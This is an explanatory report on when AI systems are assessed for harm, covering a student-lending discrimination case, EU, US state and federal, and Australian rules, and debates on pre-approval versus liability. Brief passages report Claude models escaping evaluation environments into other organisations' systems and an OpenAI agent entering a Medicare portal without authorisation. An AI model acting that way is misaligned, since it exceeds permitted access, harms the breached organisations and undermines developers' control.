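# Assessing AI harms before or after deployment

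## What it means to assess an AI system before or after it is used

In this report, assessing an AI system means finding out how it affects the people an organisation uses it on. An assessor can do this before the system is used, by examining its design, data and behaviour on test cases, or afterwards, from records of what happened to people. Drug and aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator before they can sell their products. Most companies that make AI systems face no such requirement, and outsiders tend to study a system's effects only after somebody has complained of harm. Regulators, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether assessment should come before use, for which systems, and at what cost.

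### One lending model from design to use

The case of Earnest Operations, a student lender, shows the points at which an AI system can be assessed. This account of it comes from the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that closed the state's investigation of the company. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing by signing.

In 2015 Earnest launched a product for refinancing student loans. Its first model was a scorecard. People at the company picked variables that they expected to predict default and gave each a weight, and the program calculated a score from them. A higher score meant a better interest rate. One variable was the "cohort default rate", a US Department of Education figure for how often borrowers from a given college default. An applicant's score therefore depended partly on how other people from the same college had repaid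 their loans.

Before the model was built, anyone reading the list of variables could have asked which colleges have high default rates and who attends them. Once the scorecard was ready, but before using it on customers, Earnest could have run it on old or invented applications and compared the scores of Black, Hispanic and white applicants. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest never tested its models for such differences, and that the default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often. Company policy required employees to certify in writing to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the fair-lending policy, but according to the state, no employee ever did so.

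After launch, there were more opportunities to assess the system. Approval rates and interest rates could now be measured by group. Refused applicants got letters that by law had to give specific reasons, but the list staff chose from sometimes lacked the educational variables, so someone rejected because of their college might be given a different reason. Each change to the software was another chance to check it. Earnest dropped the default rate from the scorecard in September 2017, launched a second student-loan product in 2019, and until June 2023 kept a rule that automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card. The state announced its $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). This was ten years after the launch and nearly eight years after Earnest removed the disputed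 variable from the scorecard.

### Rule timing and scrutiny timing

Ex ante assessment examines a system's likely effects before deployment, and ex post assessment examines its actual effects afterwards, often because someone has reported harm. A system is deployed when it first affects people outside the team that built it. Earnest's scorecard was deployed when it scored its first real application. Earnest both built and used its models, but often a provider builds or sells the system and a separate deployer, such as a bank, uses it on people.

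The terms "ex ante" and "ex post" can mislead when applied to regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI policy, uses "ex post regulation" to mean rules about outcomes once an activity has begun, such as drug companies' liability for harm after a commercial release. But an investigation that is ex post, because it starts after the harm, may examine whether the company met a duty that applied earlier.

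*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes rule timing, the stage of a system's life that a rule governs, from scrutiny timing, the stage at which someone checks that the company kept the rule. It divides the system's life into three stages. Before training there is no model, so a rule can only restrict what goes into it, such as the input data or the type of model. After training but before deployment, there is a finished model that someone can inspect and run. After deployment there are outcomes. (The paper calls these stages ex-ante, ex-interim and ex-post; ex ante assessment as defined above covers both stages before deployment.) A check can happen at or after the stage the rule governs but not before it, so only six of the nine pairings are possible.

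| Stage the rule governs | Check before training | Check after training, before deployment | Check after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | An authority reads the lender's list of planned inputs and grants a licence only if race is not among them | An outside body searches the finished model for the banned input before the lender may launch it | An investigator looks for the banned input only after approval rates turn out to differ by race |
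| After training, before deployment | Impossible | A regulator runs the finished model on a simulated recession and decides whether the lender may use it | After a wave of refusals to women, a court asks whether the lender had a sound business reason for choosing this model |
| After deployment | Impossible | Impossible | A regulator compares the loans that each group actually received and fines the lender if the gap is too wide |

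Earnest's case falls into several cells. The settlement bars Earnest from using college default rates or college rankings in future models. This rule covers the models' inputs, but Earnest demonstrates compliance in yearly reports while the models are in use. The alleged failure to test for racial differences was at least partly a failure to test before launch, and the state investigated it years afterwards. The settlement also requires Earnest to test its lending models every year and after certain events, such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee.

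Waiting until a model is in use to check whether the lender met its earlier duties saves money. Inspecting a model and its training data takes skilled people, and an authority that does so only when the outcomes look bad will do so rarely. By then, however, the lender has already refused the first applicants. Judging by outcomes alone is even cheaper, but it confuses the lender's conduct with luck, because the number of borrowers who default depends on who applies and how the economy fares as well as on the lender's model. Gillis and colleagues therefore put particular value on rules that apply once a model is finished but before it is used, and they support this view with a formal model of a lender and its regulator.

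Human decision-makers can hardly be assessed this way before they start work, since nobody can run a loan officer on ten thousand test cases. Earnest used both a scorecard and human underwriters, who in practice could override the scorecard until 2018 and had no written policy on how to make exceptions. An assessor could have tested the scorecard in advance, but the underwriters' habits came to light only through their decisions and internal messages, some of which discussed individual colleagues' biases.

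The line between a finished model and a deployed one is less sharp than it appears in the table, because developers test repeatedly and a small trial can become actual use. Under the definition above, a pilot that refuses one real applicant is already deployment, whatever the company calls it. At any stage, some rules require specific conduct, such as leaving out a variable, while others only require the company to follow a process, such as identifying risks and recording how it dealt with them.

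### Why software usually reaches people unexamined

*There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), an early article on the problem in *Nature*, said that there were "no agreed methods" for assessing the lasting effects of AI systems on people, although hospitals and courtrooms already used them. The article called the most common response to such concerns "deploy and comply", in which a company releases a system, follows the law and industry practice, and repairs whatever causes an outcry. Google made such a repair in 2015 after its image software labelled a Black couple as gorillas. This approach left companies fairly free to try out their systems on the public. Design methods that consult future users did not fill the gap either, because they mostly assume that the system will go ahead.

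Crawford and Calo called for a "social-systems analysis", which would trace a system's effects on everyone concerned from its conception through to its regulation. One of their examples shows what this could add to a technical test. A model for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications recommended that doctors send asthmatics home, although asthmatics are at high risk. The hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of patients who needed further care, and the model was trained on those records. The model was accurate in most situations, but someone who knew the ward's routine could have foreseen this error.

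Tests of what AI models can do are now widespread, but studies of how the models affect people are patchy. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers averaged 0.77, which is below the score for a vague mention, while third parties averaged 2.64. Developers' reporting on bias and the environment had also declined. The gap is partly due to the study's method, since the researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these topics. The scores also measure how detailed the reporting was, not whether the evaluations were sound.

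Products built on such models look little better. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human involvement. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Some of those companies may have run tests without disclosing them, but outsiders still have nothing to check. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complains that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. In the United States, the government's tests for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are voluntary and concern hacking, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI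 models’ hacking powers*. The White House had still not published the testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Part of the explanation is that legislators have usually required advance approval only for certain classes of product, such as new medicines. Programs that rank loan applicants were not in such a class, so Earnest could use its scorecard without any authority approving it first. Fair-lending law applied from the first day of use, but nobody had to verify compliance before then. The EU's AI Act now requires advance checks for uses that it classes as high-risk.

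Sorting by class also assumes that someone can say what the product is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model may draft letters in one office and screen job applicants in another. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied run on one of three model families, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of their case studies is HubSpot, whose platform lets businesses assemble their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model, so each has only part of the information an assessor would need.

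Developers hold much of the remaining knowledge about their models. Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can report reliably on where the data came from, who labelled it and what the computing cost, and that they have little reason to volunteer this information. One company employee told them that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that firms leave out environmental figures because they do not want to look bad. Gillis and colleagues note that privacy or intellectual property may prevent even a willing lender from sharing a model in full, and that a regulator may not be able to understand a complex model anyway. The regulator then works from a simplified description, and the quality of the assessment depends largely on whether that description keeps the feature the regulator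 is worried about.

Companies have reasons to release an AI system now and repair it later, although repair is harder than it looks. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing, and the company can alter it the same day. Competition also encourages early release. Kolt (2024) observes that leading AI laboratories are under pressure to outpace one another whatever the social consequences, and that they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. But altering a system does not reverse its past decisions. Deleting a variable in 2017 did not reprice the loans Earnest had already made. The Attorney General also alleges that Earnest designed the model for its 2019 product, wholly or partly, to replicate earlier refinancing decisions. A model that replicates earlier decisions can be influenced by a discarded variable even if it never uses that variable.

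Many harms also can't be detected from a single case. An applicant who is refused a loan sees only that refusal, which may well be justified. Only someone who can compare thousands of decisions, usually the lender, can see the pattern. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson describes this as typical of innovation, where the benefits tend to be expected, concrete and immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse and delayed and fall on people collectively. As a result, nobody in particular has a strong reason to look for the harms.

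### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects both ex ante and ex post assessment. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control is harder by then largely because firms and customers have arranged their affairs around the technology and will defend it.

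Collingridge did not conclude that controlling technology is hopeless, although the strongest form of his dilemma would imply it. He assumed that forecasts would fail and looked for choices that would still work when they did: keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that perform acceptably despite mistakes, and managing entrenchment before it becomes hard to reverse. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, and often reduce his advice to watching for errors and keeping them correctable.

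Parson thinks the record of controlling technology since the 1970s is better than the dilemma would predict. New technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms, so a regulator who understands a pollutant does not need to understand the engine that emits it. In civil aviation, where rare disasters are hard to foresee, engineers and operators have built precaution into equipment, procedures and training. Control has worked least well where the causal mechanism is new, where the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is diffuse and hard to define. The dilemma is therefore probably much more serious for some AI systems than for others. General-purpose AI seems diffuse and hard to define, but a lending scorecard is not. Its harms can also come from a familiar mechanism, since it was already known before 2015 that an innocent-looking variable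 can stand in for race.

There are four competing positions on when to assess an AI system. Defenders of free release would let providers and deployers put systems to use without permission and hold them liable (legally bound to pay) for the harm they cause. Advocates of an approval regime would ban the sale or use of certain systems until an authority has accepted evidence about them. Supporters of impact assessment would require organisations, before a system is used, to study and publish whom it may affect, how, and what they will do about it. Proponents of staged release would widen a system's use step by step, with a check at each step and post-market monitoring (systematically collecting evidence about a product while it is in use).

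## What the law requires before an AI system is put to use

As of December 2026, no AI law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a company to get official approval before it scores loan applicants with a model like Earnest's or releases a new frontier model. Legislators have mostly required companies to test, document and disclose, and have left them to check their own work. Over the past year, legislators have postponed or repealed some of the stricter requirements.

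### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. It classes two groups of systems as high-risk. One is AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, which often need a certificate from an outside body anyway. The other is AI for certain stand-alone uses, including hiring, marking exams, policing and deciding who gets credit. Providers of some other systems, such as chatbots, must ensure people are told they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes no duties before launch on most remaining software.

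Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, examine the training data for bias, test the system against measures chosen in advance, write technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The system must then undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements for its class. For nearly all stand-alone uses, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider carries out the assessment without any outside party. The provider reviews its own documentation and, once satisfied that the requirements are met, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system.

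Biometric systems such as face recognition are the main exception. If the provider has not fully applied official technical standards, it needs a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The notified body can refuse the certificate, while no one has the power to refuse a credit model.

National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, can still demand the documentation later and order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system. So the rule governs the finished model, but officials usually examine it after deployment. The Act is stricter about trials. An authority could block a small trial of a hiring program beforehand, but not its sale. Under Article 60, a provider that wants to test a listed high-risk system on real people before launch must submit a plan to the authority. The authority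 can reject the plan, although 30 days of silence normally counts as approval.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies providing public services, and firms that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do to them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The article does not give the authority power to approve or reject the use, so a deployer whose assessment identifies serious risks may still go ahead unless another rule prevents it.

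A general-purpose model has no single use to classify, so the Act has separate rules for it. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers and can run its own evaluations. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but providers do not need permission from either body to release one.

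### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
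| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by providers | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The dates for the new bans come from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, and the marking date from the law firm VdA. Credit assessment and employment are among the postponed uses, according to the National Law Review. A European lender could therefore launch Earnest's scorecard today without a conformity assessment or a fundamental rights impact assessment.

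A practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards that would turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into tests were not ready. Providers that check their own systems need these standards to check against. The new dates give the EU's standards committee time to publish them, according to the Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog. The blog also notes that enforcement can begin in practice only once each member state has set up its market surveillance authority, even though those authorities have had their legal powers since August.

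The effects of the postponement may last longer than sixteen months. Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could keep using it without ever meeting the requirements, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

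European data protection law, which has applied since 2018, fills part of the gap. A company that plans to make significant decisions about people by automated profiling must first assess the risks to them. If it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority can forbid the processing. But this check depends on the company reporting that its own safeguards are inadequate, which few companies have any reason to do.

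The Omnibus also made it easier to test for bias before deployment. A lender usually needs data on ethnicity to find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. One of the main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) is a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

### Washington's voluntary review of frontier models

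The US government's closest thing to an advance check is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It covers only models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring these abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

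The length of that window was disputed. A draft that the White House rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), and some in the industry had pushed for 14. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, regardless of what the agencies find in that time.

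An official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework for these tests but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, so outsiders do not know which models count as covered or what the tests measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, which leaves no outsider in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, act as independent assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision. One reason to keep the tests secret is that a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, as well as developers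 who want to stay under the threshold. But secrecy also means that if the threshold is too high, a dangerous model could skip the review without the public learning of it.

On 29 September the White House added a second voluntary arrangement. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should monitor the models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team and then an independent outsider check those controls, and report to a committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

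The reference to training matters because some recent incidents happened before release. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. A law that takes effect only when a product goes on sale would not cover these cases.

### State laws on frontier models

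Binding duties for frontier developers in the United States come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to involve any. The law also protects employees who raise concerns and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state.

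The law counts an event as "catastrophic" only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that unjustly denied loans to thousands of qualified borrowers would not come under the law.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers face something close to Collingridge's dilemma, since early rules may entrench mistakes and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the problem by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the results, and public bodies then verify the claims. Verification is the less developed part so far. No state official has to read a company's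 report before the model is released, and *Trust but Verify* recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to publish the required disclosures or breaks its own framework, but it is much harder to penalise a company that honestly follows a weak framework.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider the remaining differences minor but meaningful, and think the convergence matters more.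 Illinois's legislature sent the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act to the governor on 26 June 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely mirroring the New York and California laws. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also centre on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### State laws on automated decisions

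Decisions about loans, jobs and housing fall under different laws. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the broadest attempt by an American state to regulate such decisions, but the legislature delayed it to 30 June 2026 and then repealed it before it took effect. The Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments every year.

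Colorado's replacement for its AI Act, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps duties to disclose, explain and keep records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A lender in Colorado will have to tell people about a decision that went against them, but will not have to study beforehand whom its model might wrongly refuse. The new law reaches further than the old one by covering financial services and healthcare, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It also stops developers and deployers from shifting responsibility for discrimination claims by contract.

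Neither Colorado law applies in December 2026. The new one is due to start on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). A legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could also delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

California still requires an assessment before use. Under regulations its privacy agency completed in 2025, a business must weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy before it uses technology to replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as hiring or housing. If the processing began before 2026 and continues, the business has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. The agency can demand the full assessment but does not approve it. The regulations also mention lending, but California's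 privacy law exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, which probably includes most of what a lender like Earnest would collect. Older, narrower rules for federal agencies in Canada and hiring software in New York City also require a check before use.

### Whether federal law will override the states

The Trump administration wants a single national rule. In December 2025 the president signed an order that threatens to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy, and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits this one with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, though it did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

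Properly overriding the state laws would take an act of Congress, and so far there are only drafts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would block state laws for three years. It would also put much of the California model into federal law. A September draft from Senate negotiators goes further. It would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That would be the first general power in American law to refuse the release of an AI model. The states would lose their own rules in exchange, which would be a poor bargain if the federal government seldom used the power.

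### Australia's planned standards

Australia's proposal grew out of an incident on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator and binding standards for every frontier AI company operating in the country, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

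According to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026), the companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, submit to independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and update their practices. The Australian government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluation, and the regulator could penalise a company that turned it away, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). This would go further than California, where a developer may simply report that no outsider took part in the evaluation.

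There is no bill yet, and the government expects to legislate in early 2027. The announced duties don't specify whether the evaluation must come before release or whether a bad result could prevent release. If the answer to both is no, Australia will require evaluation but not approval. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the people qualified to do the testing will come from. The duties are not aimed mainly at businesses that only use AI. From 10 December 2026, a separate privacy rule will require many of these businesses to disclose in their privacy policies how they automate significant decisions, but not to assess the effects first.

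The table shows the position of each system in December 2026.

| System | Duty before use | Checker | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, stand-alone high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Conformity assessment | The provider; a notified body for some biometric systems | Only the notified body, where one is involved |
| EU, high-risk AI in regulated products (from August 2028) | The product's existing safety procedure, with AI requirements added | Often a notified body | Yes, where the product needs a certificate |
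| EU, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Fundamental rights impact assessment | The deployer, which sends the results to an authority | None |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | Evaluation and reduction of risks | The provider; the AI Office may test | None before release; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU, data protection law (in force) | Risk assessment for automated profiling | The company; an authority if high risk remains | Yes, if the company refers the case |
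| US, Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Up to 30 days' government access | The National Security Agency and other agencies | None |
| California (in force), New York (from January 2027) and Illinois, frontier models | Published safety framework and risk report | The developer | None |
| California, automated decisions (in force) | Privacy risk assessment | The business; the privacy agency may ask to see it | None before use |
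| Colorado (due January 2027) | Disclosure and records, but no impact assessment | The attorney general, afterwards | None |
| Australia (no bill yet) | Independent evaluation, timing undecided | The AI Safety Institute | Undecided |

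## The case for free release and liability afterwards

The laws described above mostly let a company release an AI system on its own judgement, and defenders of free release think they should. The best-known defender is Adam Thierer, a policy analyst now at the R Street Institute, who calls the position "permissionless innovation". In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he defines it as letting people try out new technologies and business models by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm to society. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the release, whereas the opposite view, the precautionary principle, requires developers to show first that their invention is harmless.

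### Permissionless innovation

Thierer's main argument is that the harm done by holding back a product is hard to see, because the people who would have gained from it don't know what they missed, while people hurt by a released product can complain. The rules barred commercial use of the internet until about 1990, and nobody knew how much the ban was holding back until it ended. A smaller example is Free World Dialup, an American start-up of the early 2000s that offered free calls over the internet. Its lawyers asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telephone regulations did not apply to it. The commission agreed after 18 months, but by then Skype, whose foreign founders had not sought a ruling, was too far ahead to catch. This account comes from one of the start-up's lawyers, and the loss fell mostly on the company, since callers got much the same service from Skype.

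In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (2017), Thierer replies to critics that people who use the phrase "permissionless innovation" mostly mean "don't rush to regulate" and rarely call for abolishing any law or agency. When a product causes trouble, he would rely first on education, social pressure and the industry's own standards. He would then turn to laws that apply to every business, such as the right to sue for injury (alone or in a class action), contract law, and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. He thinks any new technology rule should pass a cost-benefit test and expire within two years unless lawmakers renew it. Massachusetts took roughly this course with Earnest when it applied existing law years after the scorecard's launch.

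The exception for serious harm could be wide. In an interview with the Manhattan Institute, Thierer gives a new drug as an example of it. Someone who thinks frontier models resemble new drugs can therefore accept his principle and still want models to need government approval before release. Much of the argument in 2026 was about whether that comparison is right.

### The 2026 arguments against vetting models

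In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public for the time being, because tests had shown that the model could find and exploit security flaws in software throughout the economy. Some White House officials then pushed for the government to vet new models before release, and one of them, Kevin Hassett, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines. The order President Trump signed in June made the review voluntary, but by then the proposal had drawn several replies.

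Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that the comparison with drugs fails. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so a trial can measure the limits of its risks, but a language model's behaviour depends on a nearly endless range of inputs and uses, and even its developer can't predict all its mistakes. An earlier AEI post, *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), says that managing a harm requires defining it, detecting it and designing a way to prevent or reduce it. Nobody can list every use of a general model beforehand, so developers will at best manage the harms they have already met, such as biased answers.

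This is a good reason to distrust a certificate that declares a general model safe, but a much weaker reason not to check a single-purpose lending scorecard. It is also a problem for liability, because the threat of a lawsuit makes developers take precautions only against harms they can imagine. If nobody foresees a harm, a court can compensate the victims, but the threat of a lawsuit could hardly have prevented it. At most, the threat gives developers a general reason to look harder for problems or to release less widely. AEI also accepts that learning from experience has limits. It argues that where a catastrophe is possible and nobody knows how likely it is, the government should step in once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent, but it does not explain in the post how to recognise that point.

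Lyons thinks that approval would reduce some risks but would give at most a "false sense of security". Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, uses the same phrase in an article on the website of Encode, an AI policy group. He points out that developers can learn little in a laboratory about a technology that people will use in so many settings, and wants them to keep monitoring and modifying their models after release. The worry is that people will stop looking for problems once an official has approved the product. Lyons gives no example of this happening, and whether it would happen probably depends on what officials certify. A statement that a model failed a particular set of hacking tasks should make fewer people complacent than a stamp marked "safe".

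Courts deal with harm that has already happened. Lyons expects lawsuits to show, case by case, which abilities, uses and design choices injure people, and expects industry standards to grow out of the results. He admits this is slower and messier than licensing. But lawsuits that settle produce less of the public knowledge he is counting on. Earnest's case settled, so no court decided whether a lender may use college default rates, and other lenders learned only what Massachusetts objected to.

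He also cites Mythos as proof that companies can police themselves. Anthropic found the danger in its own tests, held the model back, and gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, to let them strengthen their defences. No law required this. But one company's restraint is weak evidence of how its competitors will behave, as OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare intrusion suggests.

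In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation calls AI models information products, closer to publishing or speech than to drugs. American law generally doesn't require publishers to get permission first, and it deals with fraud or defamation afterwards. This analogy works better for a chatbot's opinions than for an agent that breaks into a network or a model that sets interest rates.

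Castro and Lyons both expect approval to slow the industry down. Castro observes that developers produce new models within months, while the safety review of a new aircraft takes five to nine years. The reviews under discussion in Washington, however, would have lasted weeks or months. Castro also notes that people could still download foreign models that had not gone through an American review. Lyons adds that large companies can afford a licence more easily than start-ups can, which may be one reason OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for licensing in 2023.

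Castro also fears that once a release needs permission, officials can delay the products of companies they dislike. The government was able to stop a release without a licensing law. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models, according to the Center for American Progress, which considers the administration's measures together to be de facto licensing. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Mythos and another model, Fable. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut both models down. Weeks later, after private negotiations, it brought Fable back with tighter safeguards.

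Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes licensing, but in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) he concludes that the White House's approach may be worse than an "FDA for AI". Outsiders do not know what made the models too dangerous or what made them safe again, whereas an agency set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and hear objections. Londoño wants Congress to write clear rules that apply only to significant risks. Castro would rather give more money to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with their developers. So even Castro supports testing frontier models, but he objects to giving the government the power to block their release.

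### Shavell's four determinants

None of these writers says how likely a lawsuit must be, or how much a company must be able to pay, for liability to be enough. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, addressed that problem in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

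People and firms often know more than regulators about the risks they create, which favours liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the example of a man cutting down a tree in his backyard, who knows much more about the danger to his neighbour's garage than any authority could. For some health and environmental risks, though, a regulator's experts may know more than the firm. With AI, the provider and the deployer may each know only part of what matters, as with HubSpot's agents.

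Liability also tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone has suffered harm, while a regulator has to check careful and careless firms alike. Each case is expensive, however. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives. Ordinary insurance could compensate people far more cheaply, so liability is worth its cost only if it makes firms more careful.

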